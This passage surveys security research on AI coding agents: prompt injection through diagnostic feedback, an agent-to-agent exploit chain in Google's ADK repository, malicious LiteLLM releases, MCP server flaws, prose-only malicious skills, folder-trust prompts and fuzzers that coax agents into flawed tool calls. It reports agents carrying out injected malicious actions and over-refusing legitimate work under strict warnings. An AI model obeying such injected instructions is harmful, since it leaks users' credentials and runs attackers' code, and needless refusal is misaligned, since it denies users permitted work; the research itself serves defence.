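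Researchers gave agents a small to-do-list application with a fault to repair, and put the same malicious instruction, identical to the byte, in one of three places. The first was a static document about debugging the application. The second was a runtime log, which recorded the failure but did not respond to the agent's actions. The third was diagnostic feedback, an error message that the application's backend returned when the agent called it.

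The researchers used three malicious actions: collecting account information, sending an API key to another server, and changing a file's permissions. They ran each action 15 times for every combination of place and model, with both models running in mini-swe-agent, a research framework for coding agents. The table shows how often the agent carried out the malicious action:

| Place of the instruction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
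|---|---|---|
| Static file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Runtime log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Diagnostic feedback | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The low rates do not mean the agent missed the instruction, because the task told it to read the relevant file or log. A likely explanation is that models treat an error message as advice on how to finish the job. Repetition may also have helped, because the backend could return the instruction each time the agent retried, while the file and the log stayed the same.

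A larger test of diagnostic feedback covered ten malicious actions, five models and four programming languages, and the attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). Every trial used a version of the same to-do list, so the rate in real projects could be quite different.

The attack succeeded less often in commercial coding agents than in mini-swe-agent running the same models. The success rate was 61.3% in Codex, compared with 84.7% for the same model in mini-swe-agent, and 58.7% in Claude Code, compared with 98.0%. Some of this resistance depended on the message's wording. Neither product ever changed a file's permissions when the message named the operation explicitly, but when the message described it as a repair, Codex made the change in 46.7% of trials and Claude Code in 40.0%.

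Fu and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the agent's instructions. With a general warning about unsafe error messages, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden operations reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then refused so much legitimate work that they completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable harmless tasks.

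On GitHub, an attacker might be able to write an agent's diagnostic feedback without controlling a service. The attacker can submit a pull request with new tests, and if a workflow runs them and passes the failure messages to an agent, the agent receives text the attacker wrote. Fu and colleagues expect their results to extend to test output, but their experiments used only responses from a backend.

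### One agent's comment starts another agent

An agent's output can also become another agent's instructions. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports an example from the public repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents.

The repository had a triage agent that read new pull requests from anyone, commented on them and added labels. It also had more powerful agents, based on Gemini CLI, that only trusted users could start. A project member or collaborator started one by writing a comment beginning with `@gemini-cli`, and the rest of the comment became the agent's prompt.

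The triage agent posted its comments from an account called adk-bot. This was an ordinary user account with collaborator status, and the agent used its personal access token, a long-lived credential that carries a user's own permissions. The triage agent's comments therefore passed the check for trusted users:

```
outsider's pull request → triage agent → comment by adk-bot → Gemini agent
```

An outsider could write a pull request that led the triage agent to post a comment beginning with `@gemini-cli` and continuing with the outsider's instructions. This made the triage agent a confused deputy, because the check covered only which account had posted the comment, not where its instructions came from.

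If the triage agent had used the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the chain should have failed, because comments posted with that token don't start new workflows. This rule keeps workflows from triggering each other in an endless loop, but it doesn't cover personal access tokens.

Lisichkin tested the attack in a replica of Google's setup. The model didn't follow the injected text at first, but did when Lisichkin presented the comment as a routine part of the project's review process. The write-up doesn't include a success rate. Another researcher had already made the triage agent on Google's own repository post a phrase the researcher chose, so at least the first step of the attack worked there.

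The Gemini agent had no effective limit on its tools, so an attacker could use it to run shell commands and steal its token. With the token, the attacker couldn't push code to the repository but could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and submit new ones as GitHub's automation account. The attacker could then make it look as though a maintainer had requested an automated review of a malicious pull request and the reviewer had approved it, though a person would still have had to merge the change. Google hardened the repository but did not pay a reward, because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer.

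Soon after Lisichkin found this flaw, Google added two workflows with the same weakness. One analysed issues from outsiders, and the other wrote a fix when a trusted user commented `/adk-issue-fix`. The first agent posted as adk-bot, which counted as a trusted user, so text injected into an issue could make it post that comment and start the second agent. The second agent's command filter allowed only git and GitHub's command-line program, but git can start other programs, and nothing checked the files the agent wrote. By opening an issue, an attacker could run code on the runner and read the bot's token and a Google Cloud key.

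Lisichkin could not determine from public information whether the bot's personal token could push code to the main branch. The workflow definition granted permission to change the repository's code, but that permission applies only to the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and this workflow used the bot's token instead. Google replied that code from the repository went through a further internal review before reaching its codebase. The workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

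In the write-up, Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production environment. The conference abstract, *I'll just call you*, describes it more modestly as "one of the first documented agent-to-agent paths" to a possible supply-chain compromise. The abstract's claim fits the evidence better, because Lisichkin demonstrated the first chain in a replica and doesn't report that anyone completed it against Google.

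### Separate jobs for reading and writing

Maintainers can limit most of these attacks by dividing the workflow into jobs with different permissions. GitHub does this in Agentic Workflows, its own system for running agents in GitHub Actions. In simplified form, a workflow that comments on issues has two jobs:

```
analyse   read-only token       runs the agent and saves a proposed comment
publish   may write comments    checks the proposal and posts it
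```

The publishing job starts only after the agent has finished, so even an agent under an attacker's full control can't change the repository directly, according to GitHub's documentation. Before publishing, ordinary code checks that the workflow's author has permitted the type of change the agent proposes and that the agent hasn't proposed too many changes, for example more than three pull requests in one run. The code also removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that looks for malicious code and signs of prompt injection.

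The publishing job must treat the agent's output as untrusted. If the job pasted the proposed comment into a shell script, the 2021 flaw would return, with the agent's text in place of the issue title. The job must still pass the comment through an environment variable.

A read-only token doesn't hide other secrets on the runner, so GitHub also keeps credentials out of the agent's container. A separate proxy adds the API key to each request to the model provider, and another component holds the credentials for tools. With this setup, the agent in the run-gemini-cli case would have had no key to leak.

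Splitting the workflow into two jobs might not have stopped the ADK chain, because a comment that begins with `@gemini-cli` is still a permitted type of output. The publishing job should post with the `GITHUB_TOKEN` so its comments can't start another workflow. Lisichkin also recommends giving agents their own narrowly limited identities instead of user accounts. If a project must use a bot account, its maintainers should prevent that account from starting a privileged agent.

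Fendley and colleagues recommend allowing only authorised users to start an agent, or requiring a maintainer to approve each outside request. This prevents outsiders from starting the agent directly, but a maintainer could still start it on text that contains hidden instructions. The workflow should therefore remove hidden comments or show them to the maintainer first, and give the agent a saved copy of the text the maintainer reviewed.

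A stricter option is to keep outsiders' pull requests away from the agent. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, Agentic Workflows does this by default for pull requests from forks (other users' copies of the repository). Maintainers can make exceptions, and many public projects will want to, because they often need help reviewing outsiders' contributions.

Even with separate jobs, an attacker can get an agent to propose a patch with a subtle flaw or write a favourable review of a malicious pull request. Both are valid outputs, so the publishing job may let them through. Projects still need to require human review before a merge, and an agent's approval should not count as that review. Lisichkin credits safeguards of this kind with protecting the ADK repository.

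## Third-party components and configuration that run as code

In the GitHub cases, attackers had to get their text into a workflow that the project's maintainers had written. Someone who writes a component that the workflow uses doesn't need to do this, because the maintainers install and run the component themselves.

Most programs include packages, software that other people have published in a registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Packages depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in dozens that the developer never chose. This network of suppliers is called the software supply chain. If a package contains a mistake, every program that uses the faulty part inherits it, as applications built on Semantic Kernel did. An attacker can also publish a malicious release under a trusted name, which users then install as a routine update.

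Agent frameworks have both problems. They also load tool descriptions, packaged instructions and project settings, any of which can lead an agent to run a program.

### A calculator three layers down

The JavaScript library expr-eval evaluates mathematical expressions. A program gives it an expression and the values of the variables:

```
evaluate("price * quantity", {price: 3, quantity: 2})
```

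The library was meant to be a safer alternative to JavaScript's `eval`. But the object that holds an expression's variables could also hold functions, and the library didn't restrict which ones the expression could call. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who could influence this object could run commands on the server (CVE-2025-12735).

The expr-eval patch adds an allowlist of safe functions and makes developers register any others. Because the library had no such list before the patch, the flaw is weak evidence against allowlists, although Cohen and Fogel count expr-eval among the allowlist sandboxes that failed.

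Many developers had the library without knowing it. Docker's *Security that strengthens the ecosystem* (2025) traces how it reached Kibana, a program for displaying data from the search engine Elasticsearch:

```
Kibana → LangChain.js → expr-eval
```

LangChain.js, the JavaScript version of LangChain, had about a million downloads a week in November 2025. Every application built with it inherited the faulty code, but an attacker can exploit it only where an outsider can influence the variables. Docker writes that all these applications inherit the vulnerability, but doesn't identify a LangChain.js feature that gives outsiders this influence. Docker rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.8, while OSV's *GHSA-jc85-fpwf-qm7x* (2025) gives 8.6 and assumes an attacker with local access.

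Updating expr-eval didn't help, because its author had published no release since September 2019. The patch exists as a change to the source code, but OSV lists no fixed version of expr-eval, only version 3.0.1 of expr-eval-fork, a separate copy that other developers had started because an earlier flaw remained unfixed.

Docker replaced expr-eval in its own Kibana image and proposed the same replacement to LangChain.js. Replacing the library was wiser than patching it, because every version also has the flaw that Averlon's *CVE-2026-12866* describes in a function that compiles expressions into JavaScript. If an application uses that function, an attacker only needs to control the expression. In an agent's calculator tool, the model writes that expression.

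### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many model providers, so it often runs on machines that hold API keys. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build system. Trivy had already been compromised, and the maintainers suspect that this gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM packages. The attackers uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

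Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python processes whenever it starts. This file ran a script that stole credentials, according to *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. A Python program on the same installation could therefore trigger the theft without using LiteLLM. The script looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

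The malware was discovered because of a bug that, according to Trend Micro, made it start new processes in an endless loop until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the releases might have stayed up much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the group that first reported the compromise to PyPI, reports that someone using the owner's GitHub account closed the public discussion while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam.

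LiteLLM's notice is inconsistent about the period of exposure. A forty-minute exposure would have ended at about 11:20, but the notice warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00. The notice doesn't explain the difference, so operators should check the longer period.

People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or if another package, such as an agent framework, did so for them. The official Docker image was safe because it specifies the exact version of each package it installs. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

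### Flaws in MCP tool servers

Developers can also extend an agent by connecting it to an MCP server. The server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the types of its arguments. It runs the tools the model calls, often with direct access to the machine's files and network. MCP standardises the format of these calls but doesn't make the server check whether an argument is safe.

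*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 open-source Python, JavaScript and TypeScript MCP servers on GitHub for flaws. Its scanner, which has the same name, looks for arguments that reach a shell command, a file path or a network request without an adequate check. It ignores MCP tools meant to run any command, because those work as intended.

VIPER-MCP first traces data through the source code from a tool's arguments to a dangerous function. A second pass identifies which tool each path belongs to, because the next stage must get an agent to choose that tool. A language model then writes a request that resembles an ordinary task, and a test agent carries it out while monitoring code on the server records what reaches the dangerous function. VIPER-MCP rewrites the request if the agent picks the wrong tool, or changes the harmful value if the agent picks the right tool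 but the value doesn't reach the function.

The researchers confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, each by getting an agent to cause a visible effect, and 67 had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. One was in bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so an attacker could use a malicious path to take over the container in which bytebot runs. Passing the path in an argument list would remove this flaw, as it did in Network-AI.

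The 106 flaws are a minimum for these servers, because VIPER-MCP doesn't look for SQL injection or missing logins and can't fully test servers that depend on an unavailable outside service. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws, it succeeded against 120, but 67 of the 130 were included because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws earlier. If it found all of those again, it succeeded against 53 of the other 63.

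Models sometimes prevented an attack by accident. When using one server for Git commands, the agent kept converting suspicious characters in the argument into a harmless form, so VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to run a command.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to write attacks, but this tendency to refuse gave little protection when it was the agent receiving them. With Haiku writing the attacks, VIPER-MCP succeeded against at most two of the 130 servers. With GPT-5.4-mini writing them and Haiku as the agent, it succeeded against 83, compared with 84 to 88 for the other four models tested as the agent. Haiku had information about the flaw when it was writing an attack, but as the agent it received only a plausible request and a list of tools.

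### Warnings in tool descriptions

Maintainers of MCP servers can be slow to fix vulnerabilities. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers, just over half of them command injection. Fixes took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Four of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

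Shi and colleagues therefore left the server's code unchanged and tried changing what the model reads. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate which kinds of attack the tool might allow. It then adds a warning to the description, explaining which arguments could be dangerous and which requests the model should reject. In an optional second step, the model reconsiders each call before the server receives it.

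They tested this with 792 malicious requests and one model, GPT-4o. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Warning in the description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the likely flaw, so SpellSmith's analysis of each tool adds little. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious. Having the model reconsider the call without a warning worked better than any warning alone.

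That suspicion could also make the model refuse legitimate requests, as agents did when Fu and colleagues gave them a list of forbidden operations. Shi and colleagues report no test of this. The 792 requests were fixed in advance, and an attacker who revised each request after a failure, as VIPER-MCP does, might succeed more often.

Warnings can still protect users who are waiting for a fix or can't change the server. But the faulty code remains, and the description doesn't protect programs that call the server without a model. The experiments also assume an honest server. The model uses the description as guidance, so a malicious server could use it to misdirect the model.

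### Skills with no malicious code

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users can download skills from public marketplaces much as they download packages. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers put malicious skills on the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw and stole cloud credentials from people who installed them.

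A skill can lead an agent to run malicious code without containing any, so scanners that look for such code can miss it. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills entirely in ordinary prose that presented a harmful action as a routine requirement of the task. The agent then wrote and ran the necessary code itself.

The researchers tested OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, each with GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, on 600 tasks in a sandbox. The table gives the success rates before automatic improvement of the skills:

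| Result of the attack | Range of average rates | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential data | 36.00% to 62.11% | 77.67% |
| Unauthorised code runs | 30.56% to 64.44% | 67.33% |

These rates apply once the agent has loaded the skill, so the chance of a successful attack on a random user is lower. The study didn't test how often people would install such a skill or how often an agent would select it over others.

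Two existing scanners, SkillScan and LLM Guard, caught up to 99.81% of skills made with older methods, which put explicit code or commands in the skill, but none of the original prose skills. The researchers then automatically revised the skills that had failed, which raised the success rate but also raised the detection rate to as much as 33.33%. The abstract's claim of a zero detection rate therefore holds only for the skills before revision.

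Liu and colleagues also conclude that models trained more heavily to follow instructions are easier to deceive. This is plausible because a skill works only if the agent obeys it, but the three models come from different companies and differ in too many ways to establish that this training is the cause.

A better scanner for prose might catch more of these skills, but it would have to separate harmful requirements from legitimate ones that use similar words. For example, a company may want its agent to send diagnostic data to a server. Whether that is safe depends on which data the agent sends and who owns the server, and it may not be possible to determine either from the skill's text.

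### TrustFall and the folder prompt

Coding agents also read settings from the project folder, which lets a team share them. These settings can list MCP servers for the agent to use and the command that starts each one. The command can name any program, so an attacker who controls the project can choose a program for the agent to start.

Before it starts these servers, the agent asks whether the user trusts the folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, compares four agents that run in a terminal. All four offered trust as the default answer, so pressing Enter once was enough to start the project's servers. The servers ran outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges. The attack didn't depend on the model's behavior, because the servers started before the model did anything.

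The four prompts gave users different amounts of information:

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder without starting the MCP servers. The newer prompt is less informative. It mentions that Claude can execute files in the folder, but a program started this way can also read files elsewhere on the machine, including SSH keys and other projects.

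Adversa AI points out that Claude Code is stricter with some other settings. If a project tries to let Claude use its built-in tools without asking, the user gets a separate red warning, and the default answer is to exit. A project that approves its own MCP servers triggers no such warning.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, declined the report as outside its threat model, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to all of the project's configuration. It had fixed a related flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in October 2025 because in that case the servers started before the user had answered whether to trust the folder. Anthropic said the red warning was an extra layer of protection for a different part of the product.

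Adversa AI includes no replies from the other three vendors. It tested their products only after Anthropic had answered, and decided that it couldn't report a convention shared by several companies to one of them. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the firm's chief technology officer says Cursor and Copilot behave the same way, with different approval messages.

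Vendors took a similar position on a related problem, in which approving a folder once has lasting effects. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, OpenAI closed a report about its Codex agent as informational, and Google closed one about Gemini CLI as intended behaviour.

Anthropic's view has precedent. A developer who runs a project's build script also runs whatever its author put there, and people don't generally call that a flaw in the build tool. The comparison is weaker for coding agents because people often open an unfamiliar project in a coding agent to find out what it contains. A user can reasonably want the agent to read the code without running it, and Claude Code's older prompt offered a similar choice.

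The case for relying on consent is even weaker on a build server, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Claude Code's official GitHub Action shows no prompt and enables the project's MCP servers automatically. If a workflow runs the Action on a stranger's pull request, a server defined in that pull request can start and read the job's secrets. Adversa AI demonstrated this in its own repository with a made-up key. GitHub normally withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests, so the danger is greatest where maintainers have changed that default. Google treated a similar problem as a vulnerability in April, when it stopped Gemini CLI from trusting a folder's settings during unattended runs.

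Adversa AI recommends letting a project propose an MCP server but not approve it. Until vendors make this change, administrators can set a central policy for Claude Code that overrides every file in the project and permits only named servers. For build servers, the firm advises running the agent only on code that someone has reviewed and requiring human review of any change to the project's MCP file.

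Searching a project for dangerous files before opening it is less reliable. Datadog Security Labs lists many other places where a project can hide code, including editor tasks, container settings and the startup files of programming languages. Some environment variables can make an ordinary program load extra code, and Datadog argues that a blocklist of them will always be incomplete. Adversa AI describes a later attack, SymJack, in which a disguised file copy adds the hostile settings after the user has trusted the folder, so a search before opening it would miss them.

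### What pins and signatures can establish

Developers have two established ways to control what they install. They can pin a package by specifying its exact version, and preferably also record a hash so that the installer rejects a file whose contents have changed. They can also check a signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file.

Pinning protected LiteLLM's Docker image from the malicious releases, but a project pinned to a vulnerable version of expr-eval or Gemini CLI stays vulnerable. Developers can reduce both risks by waiting a few days before installing routine updates, rather than avoiding them. A one-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. Security fixes need to be installed sooner, because attacks may begin within a day of an advisory, as they did with Langflow.

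A signature would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases only if the attacker couldn't use the signing key and the installer checked the signature. An attacker who controls the build system may be able to make it sign a malicious package. LiteLLM's notice describes new signatures for Docker images, although the attack involved PyPI packages. The project also compared its earlier PyPI releases with the source code on GitHub. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious versions, because their extra code was never in the repository.

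Pins and signatures work on a skill's text as they do on code. A pin ensures that the agent loads the version somebody reviewed, and a signature identifies the publisher. Neither shows that the instructions are safe, which a reviewer may find harder to judge than the safety of code. Unlike a pinned program, which does much the same thing on each run, a pinned skill may also behave differently after the operator switches to another model, even though its hash hasn't changed. Operators should therefore review skills again when they change the model.

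Pinning only partly protects against changes to MCP servers. An operator can pin a server that runs on their own machine, but the owner of a remote server can change it at any time. The agent framework could save a hash of each tool's description and ask for approval again if the description changes. That would catch new instructions to the model in the description, but not a change to the tool's code that leaves the description the same.

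For TrustFall, a hash confirms only that the developer received exactly what the project's author published, including any hostile settings. Hashes would be more useful if the agent tied the user's approval to a hash of each server's command and the files it runs, so that a later change to any of them required new approval. The user would still have to understand the first approval, which is easier if the prompt lists the programs about to start.

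## Finding these flaws by analysis and testing

A hash can confirm that a component hasn't changed since somebody reviewed it, but the reviewer may have missed a flaw. Reviewing every tool by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs that search for flaws. Some use static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Others run the agent with test inputs and monitor what it does.

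### Taint analysis on five lines of code

Taint analysis is a static method that looks for paths from a source to a sink. Suppose the shop gives its agent this tool for working out discounts:

```
@tool
def discount(formula):
    text = formula.strip()
    price = eval(text)
    return price
```

The first line makes the function available to the model. The model writes the value of `formula`, so the analysis marks that variable as tainted, meaning that an attacker may have influenced it. The third line removes spaces from both ends of the value and stores the result in `text`, which becomes tainted too. The fourth line passes `text` to `eval`, which runs it as Python. The analysis has `eval` on its list of sinks and finds no safeguard on the way there, so it reports a flaw.

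If the third line were `text = "20 * 0.9"`, the analysis would report nothing, because the model's text would no longer reach `eval`. The line `text = str(float(formula))` would also be safe, since it raises an error unless the model supplies a number. But the analysis will report a false alarm unless its rules treat the output of `float` as safe.

In a web application, the sources are usually request fields. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) instead treats calls that return a model's reply as the sources. It lists 97 such calls in model providers' software and in packages such as LangChain, and uses a language model to recognise functions that developers have written around those calls. The sinks are the same kinds of function as in older software.

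Recognising safeguards is harder. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that gives each finding a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 when a tainted value reaches a sink inside a tool function. If the scanner detects a possible safeguard, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which gives 0.18, and it hides findings below 0.30. It counts `isinstance`, which checks a value's type, as a safeguard. Checking that `formula` is a string would not block malicious text, because that text is also a string, but under these rules the check would apparently hide the flaw in `discount`.

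Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function. If the `eval` were in a separate helper, the scanner might still report the helper, but with a starting score of 0.55, because it would not detect that a tool calls the helper.

### Precision and recall

Researchers measure a scanner by its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, and its recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports. On a benchmark with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms:

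```
precision = 40 / (40 + 6) = 87%
recall    = 40 / 42       = 95%
```

These scores probably overstate Agent Audit's accuracy, because its developers also built the benchmark, which has only 22 code samples. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten of the 42 flaws with no false alarms. However, 23 of the 42 concern MCP components, stored credentials or authentication, and Semgrep had no rules for MCP settings. Part of the gap between the scanners therefore reflects what each was built to detect. Agent Audit found all 19 flaws that involve injection or code execution.

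Recall is much harder to measure on real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

### Getting the model to deliver the test

Taint analysis can report that a dangerous value might reach a sink. To confirm this, a tester has to get such a value to the sink, but in an agent the model sits between the source and the sink. The tester can only write a request, and the model must then choose the right tool and copy the test value into the right argument. Ordinary fuzzers test software with large numbers of altered inputs, but they mostly change characters at random, which rarely turns one sensible request into another.

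*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer built to solve this problem. The paper's example agent has three search tools. One searches documents with a permission check, and it passes part of its argument to `eval` if the argument contains a certain label.

AgentFuzz starts at `eval` and traces the calls back to the tool that reaches it. A language model then uses the tool's name to write a request that should lead the agent to use the tool. AgentFuzz sends the request and records which functions run.

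If the agent picks the ordinary search tool, the language model rewords the request, for example to mention permission checks. If the agent picks the right tool but the argument lacks the label, a constraint solver finds a value that satisfies the condition. To get that value into the argument, AgentFuzz finds the longest stretch of text shared by the request and the argument, assumes the model copied it, and replaces it in the request with the new value. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether `eval` receives it.

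AgentFuzz collects many requests along the way and gives each a score to decide which one to revise next:

```
score = 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 / distance − penalty
```

"Meaning" is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target. "Distance" is the number of steps in the code between those functions and the sink. The penalty grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same path, so that it doesn't get stuck. Meaning can add up to five points to the score, while distance normally adds at most half a point. Distance is the traditional measure in this kind of fuzzing, but it helped little here. AgentFuzz found 26 flaws when it picked requests at random, 27 when it used distance without meaning, and 34 with the full score.

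The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, spending up to five minutes on each of the 828 places where the agents called a sink. The 34 flaws were in 14 of the agents, and the researchers exploited every flaw by hand. For 14 of the flaws, they needed wording that overcame the model's caution or the developer's instructions. AgentFuzz raised no false alarms because it reports a flaw only after the test value has reached the sink. VIPER-MCP confirms flaws in MCP servers in much the same way.

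The paper reports a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, or 34 of 35 flaws, but AgentFuzz itself had found 34 of the 35 flaws used to measure it. Better evidence comes from a manual review of 83 of the 794 places where AgentFuzz reported nothing, one of which had a real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws across all 794, for a recall of about 78%. One flaw is too few for a good estimate, but the true recall is probably below 97%. The missed flaw needed two messages, one to store the malicious text and another to make the agent run it, and AgentFuzz tests only one message at a time.

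In one study, He and colleagues compared three tools on 35 flaws that were already public. Their own tool, TaintP2X, found 27, and LLMSmith found 17. AgentFuzz found seven of the 12 it could test. It could not run on the other 23, many of which are in libraries such as LangChain. Static analysis can cover far more software because it doesn't need a working application.

It also raises more false alarms. On 4,772 repositories, TaintP2X's tracing steps produced 95 real findings and 168 false ones. A language model's review reduced these to 78 real and 36 false. The review therefore seems to have discarded 17 real findings, although the paper counts only four. Developers had confirmed seven flaws by the time the paper appeared.

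### Flaws that need several tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine. A tester who examined only the download tool would find nothing wrong.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such chains by working backwards from tools that contain a sink. It links two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or stores data the other can read later. A language model discards chains that wouldn't make sense as a task. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found 183 correct, a precision of 91.5%.

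The agent then has to call the tools in the planned order. It did so in 27% of runs with ChainFuzzer's first request. ChainFuzzer compares the agent's calls with the plan and repairs the request, for example, by adding a step that creates a missing file. This raised the rate to 95%. Finally, ChainFuzzer places test data in the user's message or in outside content such as a web page, and disguises the data if the model refuses to pass it on.

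ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agents, and 302 of them involved more than one tool. That total is doubtful because ChainFuzzer counts a command injection whenever test data reaches a function that runs commands, and the paper describes no step that excludes tools meant to run any command. VIPER-MCP did exclude such tools. ChainFuzzer also reports no CVE numbers or developer confirmations.

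In 225 of the 365 cases, the test data came from the user's own message. On a public service that user could be an attacker, but someone who runs an agent on their own laptop can usually run commands without it. The other 140 cases, which began with outside content, are stronger evidence of danger because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

### An audit of one agent's source code

OpenClaw runs on a user's own computer, where it can use the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the code around its model, including the parts that build prompts, load skills and check permissions. They collected 446 published OpenClaw advisories whose vulnerable code they could recover. They wrote a set of rules, ClawAudit, from the 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested it on the 217 published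 later.

Many of the rules look for code that omits a step, such as checking whether a file is a link before opening it. The researchers wrote one version for Semgrep and another for CodeQL, which can also examine relations between functions. On the 217 later advisories, the rules raised Semgrep's recall from 22% to 67% and CodeQL's from 14% to 75%.

This measure of recall is generous because ClawAudit gets credit for a flaw if it raises any warning in a file that the repair changed, even if the warning is about something else. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code, they got 3,473 warnings from Semgrep and 3,756 from CodeQL. They checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged three from each correct, a precision of 12%. They counted a warning as correct if the code matched the pattern in the rule, whether or not anyone could exploit it. The rules that produced the most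 warnings had no correct ones in the sample, so overall precision may be even lower.

False alarms often arose because the rules rely on a variable's name to indicate whether an attacker controls it. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the broad rules only with further analysis.

Some flaws, such as a missing blocklist entry, have no pattern that a scanner can recognise without a list of what should be blocked. The Semgrep version caught six of the 16 incomplete blocklists in the advisories, and the CodeQL version caught eight. Cohen and Fogel could measure what was missing from the blocklist in n8n's expression engine because a published standard lists every type of JavaScript syntax, but few blocklists have such a reference.

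### The same call in different surroundings

Cui (2026) argues in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* that a scanner should report what surrounds a sensitive call as well as the call itself. In the paper's example, three tools all run a shell command. The first runs whatever the model writes, the second replaces the model's text with a fixed command, and the third checks the text against an allowlist. A search for the function that runs commands can't distinguish between these tools.

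Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, looks for known kinds of sensitive operation and records which inputs may reach each one, what checks may protect it and what it could affect. In 67 repositories it found 23,866 such operations. It traced an input to 41% of them and found a possible safeguard for 13%. The other 59% may still be unsafe, because the tracing is mostly local and can miss connections.

Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours by running the code. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20 under the conditions tested. A scanner that reported every sensitive operation as a vulnerability would have been wrong about most of these. A person still has to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient, because AgentSecGraph doesn't do this.

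The studies count different things, which makes their results hard to compare:

| Tool | Input | Procedure | Sample | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Code and settings | Follows data within a function | 42 known flaws | 40 | 6 |
| AgentFuzz | Code and a running agent | Sends requests aimed at one sink | 20 agents | 34, all exploited by hand | 0 |
| ChainFuzzer | Code and a running agent | Sends requests aimed at a chain of tools | 20 agents | 365, by its own test | Not reported |
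| ClawAudit | Code | Matches patterns, including missing checks | 217 known flaws | 145 (Semgrep) or 163 (CodeQL) | 44 of 50 warnings on current code |
| AgentSecGraph | Code | Collects evidence around each sensitive operation | 67 repositories | 1 confirmed among 22 behaviours | Gives no verdicts |

### Flaws with no dangerous call

Taint analysis would not have found Langflow's missing ownership check, because a missing check involves no dangerous call for it to detect. The analysis could trace the flow's ID into the database query and correctly report no injection, since the query handles the ID safely.

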